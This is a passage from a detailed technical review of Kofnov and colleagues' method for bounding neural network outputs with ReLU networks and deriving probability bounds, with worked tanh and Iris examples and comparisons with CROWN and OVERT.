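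Smaller segments can loosen the bounds at some points. For example, when z² on [0, 1] is split into two equal segments, the chords meet the curve at z = 0.5, so the upper bound there is exact, at 0.25. With three equal segments, no chord ends at 0.5, and the upper bound there rises to about 0.278.

The monotone argument therefore needs nested subdivisions that keep all the old endpoints and midpoints. Splitting every segment into the same number of equal parts does this. In their conference slides, Kofnov and colleagues show bounds on a sigmoid with 4, 8, 20 and 36 subsegments. If the subsegments are equally wide, the steps from 8 to 20 and from 20 to 36 are not nested. The bounds are still valid, and they still converge by the h² limit.

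The h² argument requires a finite M, and the published version improved on the first in this respect. In February 2025, Kofnov and colleagues described the method as suitable for "piecewise differentiable" activations. Their published abstract instead requires the activations to be piecewise twice continuously differentiable. In the definition on the slides, the interval splits into finitely many closed pieces, and σ has a continuous second derivative on each piece, including its ends. A continuous function on a closed bounded interval has a maximum, so M exists.

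The change excludes some functions on which the construction fails, such as the activation that equals 0 for negative z and √z for positive z. This activation is continuous, non-decreasing and differentiable everywhere except at 0, but its right-hand tangent at 0 is vertical, so that tangent can't serve as a linear bound.

The stricter condition still doesn't guarantee finitely many inflection points, which the algorithm also needs. For example, the function z + z⁵sin(1/z), set to 0 at z = 0, increases on [0, 1] and has a continuous second derivative, but it switches between convex and concave infinitely often near 0. None of the usual activation functions does this, so the limitation doesn't matter in practice.

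Kofnov and colleagues illustrate the construction on the Iris dataset, which has measurements of 150 flowers from three species. They trained a network with three layers of 12 tanh neurons and three linear outputs, using sepal length and sepal width, both rescaled to [0, 1], as its two inputs. They then bounded the output for the species Setosa, before softmax, with 5 and with 10 segments for each convex or concave part of each tanh function. In the plot with 10 segments, the two bounds are almost indistinguishable from the original surface. This is consistent with the h² limit, by which doubling the segments should cut the activation errors to roughly a quarter. However, they don't report the size of the largest gap for this example, and a network with two inputs and 36 tanh neurons is limited evidence of how the method performs on larger ones.

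### Functions that are not monotone

Convolutional layers need no special treatment, since they compute weighted sums with shared weights. For functions that are not monotone or that combine several inputs, Kofnov and colleagues use small subnetworks in which every activation is monotone:

- **Absolute value:** |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).
- **Maximum:** max(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|).
- **Square:** x² = |x|², where squaring now acts only on non-negative numbers and is therefore increasing.
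- **Product:** x₁x₂ = ½[(x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²].
- **Softmax**, which turns a vector of outputs into probabilities: its i-th value is exp(xᵢ − log(exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))).

The first two are exact, because they use only ReLUs. The others bring in approximation errors. For a product of two numbers between 0 and 1, the sum x₁ + x₂ ranges over [0, 2] and the second derivative of the square is 2. With one segment per square, the upper bound can exceed the true product by at most

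½(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.375,

where the three terms are the chord gap for the square of the sum and the tangent gaps for the two single squares. The lower bound can fall short by at most ½(1 + 0.0625 + 0.0625) = 0.5625. These are large errors for a number between 0 and 1, but ten segments per square reduce both limits a hundredfold.

For softmax, the intermediate ranges become too wide. If two outputs x₁ and x₂ both lie in [0, 1], the first softmax probability lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Interval arithmetic on the formula above treats the two appearances of x₁ as unrelated, so it gives a range of 0.18 to 1.36, which includes impossible probabilities. The bounding networks still converge to the true values, but they may need more segments.

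Some non-monotone activations can be handled without a product. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, dips slightly below 0 for negative inputs, but its slope never falls below −0.13. Adding 0.13z to GELU therefore gives a non-decreasing function, which the algorithm can bound. The next weighted sum can then subtract the 0.13z.

### What earlier methods already did

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) had already used the signs of weights to choose between upper and lower bounds, and so derived explicit upper and lower functions for ReLU networks. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) extended the approach to tanh, sigmoid and other activations with a method named CROWN.

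CROWN places one line above each activation function and one below it. For example, for tanh on a range of positive values, the upper line is a tangent and the lower line is a chord between the two ends. CROWN then works backwards from the output, adding up the weights along all paths from each neuron to the output. To get an upper bound on the output, it uses a neuron's upper line if the accumulated weight is positive and its lower line if that weight is negative. The result is two affine functions of the input, with f between them.

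In the two-neuron example, using the tangent at the middle of each range, CROWN gives

0.5516x − 0.0854 ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.5454x + 0.0689.

CROWN's largest gaps are 0.085 below f and 0.094 above it, compared with 0.051 and 0.067 for the piecewise linear bounds. More importantly, Kofnov and colleagues can tighten their bounds on the same box by adding segments, while CROWN has only one line per activation. Improving CROWN's bounds substantially requires splitting the input box and running CROWN again on the smaller boxes.

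CROWN needs much less computation. Zhang and colleagues report that it takes about a minute on one CPU core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. It can also be more precise in a deep network if the piecewise linear method uses few segments. Suppose two identical ReLU neurons in the second layer receive tanh(x) + 1, which is never negative, and the output subtracts one from the other. CROWN adds the weights first, so they cancel and it returns exactly 0. The upper ReLU network uses the upper bound on tanh for one neuron and the lower bound for the other, so it returns the gap between the two bounds, which approaches zero only as the segments shrink.

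The chords and tangents also have a close precedent. Sidrane and colleagues split a function at its inflection points, bound it with chords on one side and tangents on the other, and write each result in closed form with max and min. They also place the breakpoints to minimise the area between the function and its bound. For chords, the best breakpoints t₁, t₂, … satisfy

σ′(tᵢ) = (σ(tᵢ₊₁) − σ(tᵢ₋₁))/(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ₋₁),

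so the curve at each breakpoint is parallel to the line through the two neighbouring ones. With two chords for tanh on [0, π/2], this puts the breakpoint at 0.767, very close to the midpoint at 0.785. Optimising matters more on a long interval, where tanh is almost flat over most of its length and equal segments waste pieces.

Sidrane and colleagues designed OVERT mainly to bound physical systems, such as a pendulum or a car, controlled by ReLU networks, but they also tried it on a controller with one layer of 25 tanh neurons. The bounds on the pendulum's possible states closely matched simulations, but the team didn't expect smooth activations to scale as well as ReLUs.

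OVERT passes its bounds to an optimisation solver as constraints that allow each neuron any value between its lower and upper bound. This is enough to find the worst case over a whole region, but computing a probability requires knowing which inputs keep the output below a threshold. Separate upper and lower functions of the input make this possible.

An earlier paper, *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019), also bounded one network with another, in order to make a ReLU network smaller. The method first splits neurons so that each one has outgoing weights of a single sign and either always raises or always lowers the output when its value increases. This makes the network at most four times as large. The method then merges neurons of the same type, down to as few as four per hidden layer, so that the new network's output is never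 below the original's. If the smaller network stays under an upper limit, so does the original. If it exceeds the limit, the merging may be the cause, in which case the method splits some of the merged neurons again.

The bounding networks of Kofnov and colleagues are ordinary ReLU networks, so existing software can analyse them. More recent work on abstraction doesn't always produce networks that can be used with other tools. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses CORA, a MATLAB toolbox whose simplified models do not have a standard neural network structure.

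Kofnov and colleagues describe bounding general networks with ReLU networks as the novelty of their approach in their abstract. This claim seems fair for the combination of techniques, but less so for the individual techniques. The sign rule was already in CROWN, which the first version of their paper cites, and the chords and tangents were already in OVERT, which that version does not cite. Their contribution was to combine these techniques into two explicit ReLU networks, prove that both converge to the original network, and use them to bound probabilities.

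## From bounds on the function to bounds on probabilities

The upper and lower ReLU networks bound the output at every single input. To bound probabilities, Kofnov and colleagues compare the sets of inputs on which each network stays at or below a limit y. If f_up(x) ≤ y, then f(x) ≤ y as well, because f never exceeds f_up. In the same way, f(x) ≤ y implies f_low(x) ≤ y. The three sets are therefore nested:

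{x : f_up(x) ≤ y} ⊆ {x : f(x) ≤ y} ⊆ {x : f_low(x) ≤ y}.

A set is at least as probable as any of its subsets, so

P(f_up(X) ≤ y) ≤ F(y) ≤ P(f_low(X) ≤ y).

The upper network gives the lower cdf bound L(y), and the lower network gives the upper cdf bound U(y). In the bearing example, the upper network's estimate of remaining life is never below the original network's, so it is 100 hours or less only on inputs where the original estimate is too. The argument holds for any input distribution on the box, even if the input variables depend on each other, because all three networks receive the same X.

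### The tanh example

Take f(x) = tanh(x) − 0.25·tanh(2x) again, with X uniform on [0, 1] and a limit of y = 0.25. The function and both of its bounds increase on [0, 1]. The probability of staying at or below 0.25 is therefore simply the x at which each of them reaches 0.25:

- f_up: 0.6192x = 0.25 at x ≈ 0.404
- f: x ≈ 0.462
- f_low: 0.5636x − 0.0430 = 0.25 at x ≈ 0.520

So F(0.25) is about 0.462, and the bounds are 0.404 and 0.520. (A formal certificate would round outwards, to 0.403 and 0.520.)

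After every segment is halved, the upper function near the crossing is 0.4870x + 0.0282 and the lower one is 0.6588x − 0.0577. They reach 0.25 at about x = 0.455 and x = 0.467, so the interval shrinks from 0.116 to 0.012. This is a factor of ten, although the h² limit suggests a factor of about four. The difference is partly luck, because x = 0.5 is now a breakpoint for both neurons, so both bounds touch f there, and f reaches 0.25 nearby. At y = 0.15, the same refinement narrows the interval only from 0.111 to 0.043.

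### Bounds on the input density

For densities that are harder to integrate, let φ_low and φ_up be the simpler functions that enclose the true density φ on the box. Kofnov and colleagues combine them with the two networks as follows:

L(y) = max[0, ∫ φ_low(x) dx over f_up(x) ≤ y]

U(y) = min[1, ∫ φ_up(x) dx over f_low(x) ≤ y]

For the lower bound, replacing φ_low with φ can only increase the integral. Extending the region to all x with f(x) ≤ y can only increase it further, because φ is never negative, and the result is F(y). The same argument with the inequalities reversed gives the upper bound. Clipping the bounds to [0, 1] keeps them valid because F(y) is a probability.

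To get φ_low and φ_up, Kofnov and colleagues enclose φ between two ReLU networks, each affine on every simplex of some subdivision of the box. An affine function on a simplex takes its largest and smallest values at the corners, so those values can replace it as constant bounds on that simplex.

L can fail to be a true cdf in two ways. It may never reach 1, because φ_low may integrate to less than 1. It may also decrease, because the general proof obtains φ_low by shifting an approximation of φ downwards, which can make φ_low negative where φ is close to 0. Replacing φ_low with ReLU(φ_low) fixes this second problem, and ReLU(φ_low) is still a valid lower bound on φ.

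Because the total probability is 1, bounds on P(f(X) > y) also give bounds on F(y). If f(x) > y, then f_up(x) > y, so P(f(X) > y) is at most the integral of φ_up over the inputs with f_up(x) > y. Subtracting this integral from 1 gives a second lower bound on F(y), and one can keep the larger of the two. Similarly, 1 minus the integral of φ_low over the inputs with f_low(x) > y is a second upper bound.

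Suppose the density in the tanh example is known only to lie between 0.95 and 1.05 everywhere. With the refined networks, the original formulas give bounds of 0.433 and 0.490 at y = 0.25, and the extra rule doesn't improve them. At y = 0.5, the upper network stays below the limit for x up to 0.943. The original formula gives a lower bound of 0.95 × 0.943 = 0.896, while the extra rule, which subtracts an upper bound on the complement's probability from 1, gives 1 − 1.05 × 0.057 = 0.940. With the extra rule and a non-negative φ_low, L and U also become true cdfs.

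Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues already used this rule in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (2003), where they integrate limits on a density from the left and from the right. They suggest that such bounds may go back to Markov in 1898. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* applies the same max and min to cumulative probabilities when the probability of each interval is known only within limits. Kofnov and colleagues only clip, so their bounds can be wider than necessary when the density bounds are loose.

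### From tolerance to probability error

The cdf bounds are valid even if nobody knows the tolerance ε. To predict how tight they are, assume first that the input density is known exactly. If f(x) ≤ y − ε, then f_up(x) ≤ y, because f_up is less than ε above f. So L(y) is at least F(y − ε). By the same reasoning U(y) is at most F(y + ε), which gives

F(y − ε) ≤ L(y) ≤ F(y) ≤ U(y) ≤ F(y + ε).

The gap U(y) − L(y) is therefore at most F(y + ε) − F(y − ε). If the output has a density of at most M between y − ε and y + ε, the gap is at most 2εM.

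In the first version of the tanh example, ε is about 0.067. The formula gives F(0.317) − F(0.183) = 0.579 − 0.346 = 0.233, twice the actual gap of 0.116, because the formula applies the maximum error ε at the inputs that determine the answer, where the actual errors are only about 0.033. For this function, the output density at f(x) is 1/f′(x), which is at most about 1.78 in the relevant range, so 2εM is about 0.24.

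The factor M can be large because the output density is high where a network changes slowly and many inputs produce nearly the same output. With one uniform input on [0, 1] and a slope of 0.01, the output density is 100, so a tolerance of 0.001 guarantees a probability gap of at most 0.2. M can also be infinite. If f(x) = x², then F(y) = √y, and the formula at y = 0 gives √ε. A tolerance of 0.0001 then guarantees a gap of at most 0.01. Doubling the number of segments divides the limit on ε by four, but halves the bound on the gap instead of quartering it.

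An inexact input density adds another term. Suppose φ_low and φ_up are each within η of φ everywhere, and let |K| be the volume of the box. Each integral then changes by at most η|K|, so

U(y) − L(y) ≤ F(y + ε) − F(y − ε) + 2η|K|.

This can be demanding with several inputs. If five independent inputs in the unit box each have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the density peaks at about 1,000. Keeping the last term to at most 0.01 requires η ≤ 0.005, which is five millionths of the peak. A relative error is easier to work with. If φ_low and φ_up are within a fraction r of φ at every point, the last term becomes 2r, so r = 0.5% is enough to meet the same limit.

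### Flat pieces and atoms

If F jumps at y, then as ε → 0, F(y + ε) − F(y − ε) tends to the size of the jump, which is the probability of the atom at y.

For an example, add a ReLU to the tanh network:

r(x) = ReLU(f(x) − 0.25).

This function is 0 whenever f(x) ≤ 0.25, so r(X) has an atom of probability 0.462 at 0. We can bound r above by r + ε and below by r − ε, for any ε > 0. The upper function is always positive, so L(0) = 0. The lower function gives U(0) = P(r(X) ≤ ε), which is at least 0.462. The gap between the probability bounds at 0 is therefore at least 0.462, however small ε is.

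At the atom, only the lower bound fails to converge. U(y) is at most F(y + ε), and every cdf is continuous from the right, so U(y) converges to F(y) at each fixed y as ε goes to 0. But for any given ε, the upper bound is loose just below the atom. At y = −ε/2, the true probability is 0 and U is at least 0.462.

The construction of Kofnov and colleagues does better than the shift here. It leaves ReLU neurons unchanged, so the upper network is ReLU(f_up(x) − 0.25), which is exactly 0 wherever f_up(x) ≤ 0.25. L(0) is then 0.404, rises to 0.455 after one refinement, and converges to 0.462. In some networks the gap may still not close, for example if a flat piece sends a constant value into a later tanh neuron and the bounds on that neuron don't touch the tanh curve at that value. Adding a breakpoint at that value lets the gap close.

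Another solution is to raise the limit slightly, from 0 to ε. Because L(y + ε) is always at least F(y), even the shifted bounds prove that r is at most ε with a probability of at least 0.462. The difference between a limit of 0 and a limit of 0.001 would matter in few engineering applications.

*ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) shows how to compute the probability that a ReLU network applies a particular affine function to a random input. For Gaussian mixture inputs, this amounts to computing Gaussian orthant probabilities, the chance that every coordinate of a Gaussian vector has a given sign. If the affine function is constant, its probability counts toward an atom, a single output value with positive probability. Networks that use only tanh activations are analytic functions, so unless they are constant, their output distributions have no atoms when the input has a density.

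### The universal distribution approximation theorem

Kofnov and colleagues extend the argument from networks to all continuous functions. Let X have a continuous density on an input box K, and let Y = w(X), where w is any continuous function on K. Their universal distribution approximation theorem says that ReLU networks can provide sequences of cdf bounds Lₙ and Uₙ such that

Lₙ(y) ≤ F(y) ≤ Uₙ(y) for every y in the range of w,

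and both bounds converge to F(y) wherever F is continuous. If no output value has positive probability, the convergence is uniform.

The proof takes one ReLU network within ε of w and another within ε of φ, and shifts each up and down by ε. The error Uₙ(y) − F(y) then has two parts. The first is the integral of φ_up − φ, which vanishes as the density bounds tighten. The second is the probability of the inputs with f_low(x) ≤ y < w(x), which the upper bound wrongly includes. On these inputs w(x) is at most y + 2ε, so their probability is at most F(y + 2ε) − F(y). The error in the lower bound has two matching parts.

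In their conference slides, Kofnov and colleagues describe the proof as constructive, which is true for a trained network because they can build the bounding networks from its weights. For an arbitrary continuous w, the proof relies on the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees only that such networks exist. The rest of the argument is short, so the explicit construction seems the more important result for anyone assessing a real network.

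Pointwise convergence means that at any fixed y the bounds eventually become as tight as required. The number of refinements needed may depend on y, so bounds that are tight at 0.25 could still be loose at 0.26. Under uniform convergence, the same number of refinements is enough for every y. The lecture note *Convergence in Distribution and Uniform Convergence* illustrates the difference with a triangular spike of height n between 0 and 2/n. As n grows, the spike narrows toward 0 and eventually lies to the left of any fixed positive x, so the function converges to 0 at each point, but its maximum goes to infinity.

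By Pólya's theorem, if cdfs Fₙ converge at every point to a continuous cdf F, they converge uniformly. To prove this, we choose finitely many points such that F rises by less than δ between neighbouring points. For large n, Fₙ is within δ of F at all of these points. Neither function can decrease, so they differ by less than 2δ between neighbouring points.

Kofnov and colleagues prove the uniform part of their result with Pólya's theorem, which applies to cdfs, but their Lₙ and Uₙ need not be cdfs. Either the corrections above or the inequality for U(y) − L(y) easily closes this gap in the proof. A continuous cdf is uniformly continuous, so the largest value of F(y + ε) − F(y − ε) over all y goes to 0 as ε does.

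Their condition on w is also worded slightly too weakly. They call it "nowhere locally constant", but their formula requires every output value to have probability zero. Some functions are not constant on any interval but still take some value with positive probability. One example is the distance from x to a "fat" Cantor set, which has positive length but contains no interval. Networks with the usual activations don't produce such functions.

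Convergence can be uniform even when the limiting distribution has atoms. The note *Uniform Convergence*, following a textbook by Chow and Teicher, extends Pólya's theorem to limits with jumps. At each jump of F, the values and left limits of Fₙ must converge to those of F. For r(x), the bounds from the explicit construction meet this condition, but the shifted bounds do not.

### Quantiles and averages

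The cdf bounds also give bounds on the output's p-quantile, the smallest y with F(y) ≥ p. Since f lies between f_low and f_up, its p-quantile lies between theirs. Ferson and colleagues describe the same relationship for cdf bounds in general, where an upper bound on the cdf gives a lower bound on the quantiles.

In the refined tanh example, the 90th percentile of the output lies between f_low(0.9) = 0.4735 and f_up(0.9) = 0.4845. The true value is 0.4796.

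Quantile bounds don't include the factor M. If the input density is known exactly, the quantiles of f_up(X) are at most ε above those of f(X), because f_up(X) is always less than ε above f(X). The lower bound is equally close. This holds even if the output has atoms. For a network with a nearly flat output, it can therefore be more useful to bound the 5% quantile than the probability that the output falls below a particular value.

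If u is a non-decreasing function, then u(f_low(x)) ≤ u(f(x)) ≤ u(f_up(x)) at every input, so their averages have the same order. Taking u(y) = y bounds the mean. In the tanh example, one segment per neuron gives bounds of 0.244 and 0.296 on the mean output, and the true mean is 0.268. The variance is not an average of a fixed non-decreasing function, so the variances of the two networks don't necessarily bound it.

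Probability theorists call this ordering stochastic dominance. In *On Strassen's Theorem on Stochastic Domination*, Lindvall (1999) defines one distribution as dominated by another if every bounded increasing function has an average no larger under the first than under the second. For distributions over single numbers, this is equivalent to the first cdf being at least as large as the second at every y. *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance* credits the order to Lehmann in 1955.

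Strassen's theorem, which Lindvall proves, goes in the opposite direction. If one distribution dominates another, there are two random variables with these distributions such that one is never below the other. The bounding networks already provide such variables. The theorem can't recover bounding networks from cdf bounds, though, because cdf bounds contain no information about which inputs lead to which outputs, and the variables the theorem provides need not be functions of the original input.

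### Probability boxes

In risk analysis, a probability box, or p-box, is a pair of non-decreasing functions that encloses an imprecisely known cdf. Ferson and colleagues trace these bounds to Williamson and Downs, who in 1990 also gave algorithms for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing quantities known only through p-boxes. L and U form a p-box, so they can be used directly in such calculations. For example, a planner could subtract an uncertain number of planned operating hours from the network's estimate. The result depends on how the two quantities are related. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling Dempster-Shafer theory and probability bounds analysis*, by Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, reviews methods for cases where that relationship is only partly known.

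P-boxes usually express a lack of knowledge that only new data could reduce. For a fixed network and a known input density, F is determined, so the width of the p-box comes from the approximation alone and more computation can reduce it.

According to *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (2008), a p-box is enough to represent final results when one only needs to check whether a quantity violates a threshold. A p-box also bounds the probability of an interval, since P(a < Y ≤ b) = F(b) − F(a) lies between L(b) − U(a) and U(b) − L(a). In the refined tanh example, the bounds on the probability of an output between 0.15 and 0.25 are 0.140 and 0.195, and the true value is 0.175. The relative error is much larger than for F(0.25) because the uncertainties at the two endpoints add up.

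### Several outputs

A classifier has one output for each class and chooses the class with the largest. Separate cdf bounds on these outputs don't determine how often it chooses a particular class, even if the bounds are exact. Let X be uniform on [0, 1], and consider the outputs

f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5).

The second function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Both outputs are uniform on [0, 1], so their cdfs are identical, but f₂ exceeds f₁ for every x between 0 and 2/3, so the probability that f₂ is larger is 2/3. That probability would be 1/2 if f₂ were 1 − x and 0 if f₂ were x, though f₂ would still be uniform in both cases. *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting* (2016) has a similar example of two variables with the same cdf, one of which is strictly "statistically preferred" to the other, which roughly means it is more likely to be larger.

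The missing information is the dependence between the outputs. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* passes bounds on this dependence through the network layer by layer, including the dependence the network creates by feeding the same inputs to several neurons. Kofnov and colleagues can also compute joint probabilities such as P(f₁ ≤ y₁ and f₂ ≤ y₂), and the nested-set argument applies to these too. But determining which output is larger would require many such probabilities.

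It is much simpler to bound the difference D = f₁ − f₂ as a single output. If the output layer is linear, this takes one new output neuron whose weights are the differences between the original weights. With cdf bounds L_D and U_D for this neuron,

1 − U_D(0) ≤ P(f₁(X) > f₂(X)) ≤ 1 − L_D(0).

Subtracting the weights first also makes the bounds tighter. If a hidden neuron has weight 2 in f₁ and 1.5 in f₂, its approximation error enters D with a factor of 0.5. Bounding the two outputs separately and then subtracting would give a factor of 3.5.

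With three classes, the classifier chooses class 1 when max(f₂ − f₁, f₃ − f₁) is below 0. ReLUs can express the maximum exactly, so this is again a single output with a single limit. Softmax doesn't change which class has the largest score, so there is no need to approximate it.

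## Exact probabilities for a ReLU network and their cost

On each linear region, the output of a ReLU network has the form c + v·x, so the condition c + v·x ≤ y describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Cutting a polytope with a half-space leaves a smaller polytope, over which a polynomial density can be integrated exactly.

Kofnov and colleagues turn this into an exact formula for the cdf (Theorem 3.8). Applying it to the upper and lower ReLU networks gives L(y) and U(y).

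### The calculation step by step

The theorem requires a density φ that is piecewise polynomial. This means that the box divides into simplices k₁, k₂, …, and φ equals a polynomial φᵢ on each kᵢ. The calculation then has five steps:

1. Find the network's linear regions C₁, C₂, … and the affine function on each.
2. Intersect every region Cⱼ with every simplex kᵢ. On each intersection the network is affine and the density is a single polynomial.
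3. Cut each intersection with the half-space where the output is at most y.
4. Divide what remains into simplices Tᵢⱼₛ that overlap only at their boundaries.
5. Integrate φᵢ over each of these simplices and add up the results:

F(y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₛ ∫ φᵢ(x) dx, taken over Tᵢⱼₛ.

If the network has several outputs, step 3 uses one half-space for each, and the sum is their joint cdf. The first two steps don't depend on y, so a new threshold only requires repeating the last three. Between two thresholds, L at the lower one and U at the higher one still bound F, because F never decreases.

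For step 1, Kofnov and colleagues use an algorithm from Berzins (2023), *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*. It starts with the corners and edges of the input box and goes through the neurons one at a time. For each neuron, it computes the weighted sum at every corner found so far. If the sum is negative at one end of an edge and positive at the other, the neuron switches on somewhere along that edge. The sum is affine along the edge, so interpolation gives the exact point. With values of −1 and 3, for example, the point is a quarter of the way along. The algorithm splits the edge by adding a corner there, then connects new corners that lie on the same two-dimensional face.

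Earlier methods split whole regions instead. In n dimensions, up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ regions can share an edge, so those methods can compute the same corner that many times. Berzins shows that edge splitting takes time proportional to the number of corners, apart from a sorting step that slows the current software slightly. Edge splitting handles millions of elements in seconds on a consumer graphics card.

The algorithm assumes that no existing corner lies exactly on a new neuron's boundary. Almost all ReLU networks satisfy this assumption, but the bounding networks can violate it. The upper and lower bounds on tanh both change slope at 0, so two ReLU neurons in the first layer can have the same boundary. An implementation has to merge such neurons or move a breakpoint, which Kofnov and colleagues don't discuss.

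### Integrating a polynomial over a simplex

Lasserre (2019), in *Simple formula for integration of polynomials on a simplex*, gives the formula for step 5. It applies first to the standard simplex Δ, which contains all points whose coordinates are non-negative and add up to at most 1. Split the polynomial p into parts p₀, p₁, …, p_t, where p_j contains the terms of degree j. Then multiply each coefficient by the factorials of its exponents, so that 5x₁³x₂² becomes 5·3!·2!·x₁³x₂² = 60x₁³x₂². If p̂_j is the result for p_j, then

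∫ p(x) dx over Δ = (1/n!)·[p̂₀ + p̂₁(ξ₁) + … + p̂_t(ξ_t)],

where every coordinate of the point ξ_j equals 1/[(n+1)(n+2)…(n+j)]^(1/j). Since p̂_j has degree j, the root cancels. For a single term the formula becomes

∫ x₁^a₁ ⋯ xₙ^aₙ dx over Δ = a₁!⋯aₙ! / (n + a₁ + … + aₙ)!

In Lasserre's example, integrating x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂² over the standard triangle gives 1/6 + 1/24 + 2/24 = 7/24.

Any other simplex is a stretched and shifted copy of Δ. Let a be one of the simplex's corners and M the matrix whose columns are the edges leaving a. Substituting x = a + Mu turns the density into a polynomial in u, and multiplying the integral of this polynomial over Δ by |det M| gives the integral of the density over the original simplex.

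Integrating a polynomial over one simplex takes little computation. *How to Integrate a Polynomial over a Simplex* (2008) describes algorithms that run in polynomial time for any fixed degree, even as the number of variables grows. The method is slow mainly because it has to integrate over many simplices.

### A worked example

Take two inputs between 0 and 1 and the network

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2ReLU(x₂ − 0.5).

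The first neuron's input is never negative on the square, so the neuron doesn't divide it. The second neuron switches on at x₂ = 0.5 and splits the square into two regions. In the lower half, f equals x₁ + x₂, and in the upper half it equals x₁ − x₂ + 1.

To find F(1), we restrict the lower half to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and the upper half to x₁ ≤ x₂. Each restriction leaves a four-sided shape, which splits into two triangles. If all inputs are equally likely, the probability of a triangle is its area. The last column of the table instead uses the density 4x₁x₂, which makes large values of both inputs more likely.

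| Corners of the triangle | Area | Integral of 4x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 0.5) | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| (0, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) | 1/8 | 5/96 |
| (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1), (0, 1) | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| Total, F(1) | 3/4 | 7/12 |

For the first triangle, the substitution is x₁ = u₁ + 0.5u₂ and x₂ = 0.5u₂, with |det M| = 0.5. The density becomes 2u₁u₂ + u₂², and its integral over Δ is 2/24 + 2/24 = 1/6. Multiplying by |det M| gives 1/12.

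Repeating the uniform calculation for other thresholds gives F(y) = y² up to 0.5, then y − 0.25 up to 1, and then 1 − (1.5 − y)² up to 1.5. The formula changes only at 0.5 and 1, which are output values at corners of the regions. In general, F is a polynomial in y between neighbouring corner values, and its degree is at most the number of inputs plus the degree of the density. One could therefore in principle write down the whole cdf without a grid, but a large network has far too many corners.

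### The Iris check

Kofnov and colleagues tested the calculation on a ReLU version of their Iris network, again with three layers of 12 neurons. They gave the rescaled sepal length a Beta(2, 2) distribution and the rescaled sepal width a Beta(3, 2) distribution. For independent inputs, the joint density is

72·x₁(1 − x₁)·x₂²(1 − x₂),

a single polynomial on the whole square. Neither the network nor the density needs bounding here, so the result should be the exact cdf.

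They computed the cdf of the Setosa output at 100 grid points and compared it with the frequencies in 10⁵ random samples. The two curves coincide in their plot. For 95% of samples of this size, the sampled curve is within about 0.0043 of the true cdf at every point, so the comparison could reveal errors larger than that. The agreement is good evidence that the software works on a small network. They don't report how long the calculation took.

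### How many regions there are

Each neuron in the first layer of the Iris network contributes one line, and 12 lines cut a square into at most 79 pieces. The second layer can cut each of these into at most 79 again, and so can the third, so the network has at most 79³ = 493,039 regions. In general, w flat boundaries cut an n-dimensional box into a number of pieces of order wⁿ. With L layers of width w, the bound that Kofnov and colleagues cite is of order

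w^(nL).

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that the maximum number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth. According to *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the maximum for L layers of w neurons is at least of order 2^(2Lw/3) when there are at least w/3 inputs. For three layers of 12 neurons and at least four inputs, that is about 17 million.

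Most networks have far fewer linear regions than the maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) finds that with one input and random weights, the average number of regions is roughly proportional to the number of neurons. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports counts far below the maximum both before and during training, even for tasks where more regions would help. For a typical network with N neurons and n inputs, Berzins uses Nⁿ/n! as a limit on the order of growth. This gives about 650 regions for the Iris network. For an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, it gives 20 billion, compared with a worst-case order of 10⁵¹.

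The number of inputs is therefore the main obstacle. Berzins calls edge splitting impractical for more than eight inputs, even on small networks, and cites an image classifier with 784 inputs and only 22 hidden neurons whose millions of regions took tens of hours to count on a server.

It's also hard to know the number of linear regions in advance. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions of a linear region in the literature, which give between three and seven regions for one small network in their paper. The choice of definition doesn't affect the integral, because splitting a region in two leaves the sum unchanged and a region without volume adds nothing. But under all six definitions, exact counting is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer. For networks with two or more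 hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count within an exponential factor.

### Small tolerances need many regions

Bounding a tanh network adds many more regions. With 10 segments on each side of 0, each tanh neuron becomes up to 62 ReLU neurons. The 36 tanh neurons in the Iris example then become as many as 2,232 ReLU neurons, and the region estimate Nⁿ/n! rises from about 650 to 2.5 million. This estimate is only a rough guide because a bounding network isn't a typical trained network.

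The tolerance ε shrinks with the square of the number of segments. For a network with n inputs, the number of regions grows roughly with the n-th power of the number of segments. Making ε a hundred times smaller therefore takes ten times as many segments and about 10ⁿ times as many regions, or about 100 times as many for two inputs and 100,000 for five.

A better choice of segments can't remove this growth. For example, the output of a network that adds up the squares of its n inputs, each between 0 and 1, curves like t² along any straight line. An affine function that stays on or above t² over a length d must exceed it by at least d²/4 somewhere. To stay within ε of the output, the upper network's regions can therefore have a diameter of at most 2√ε, and no shape of that diameter has more volume than a ball of radius √ε. With ε = 0.01, filling the box takes at least 32 regions for two inputs,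 19,000 for five and 3.9 billion for ten.

In practice, a computer can handle only a limited number of segments, which leaves a gap between L and U. The bounds remain valid, but with many inputs they may be too wide to be useful. Computing F(y) at a single y requires high accuracy only near inputs where the output equals y, and methods that avoid listing regions can use this.

### The cost within each region

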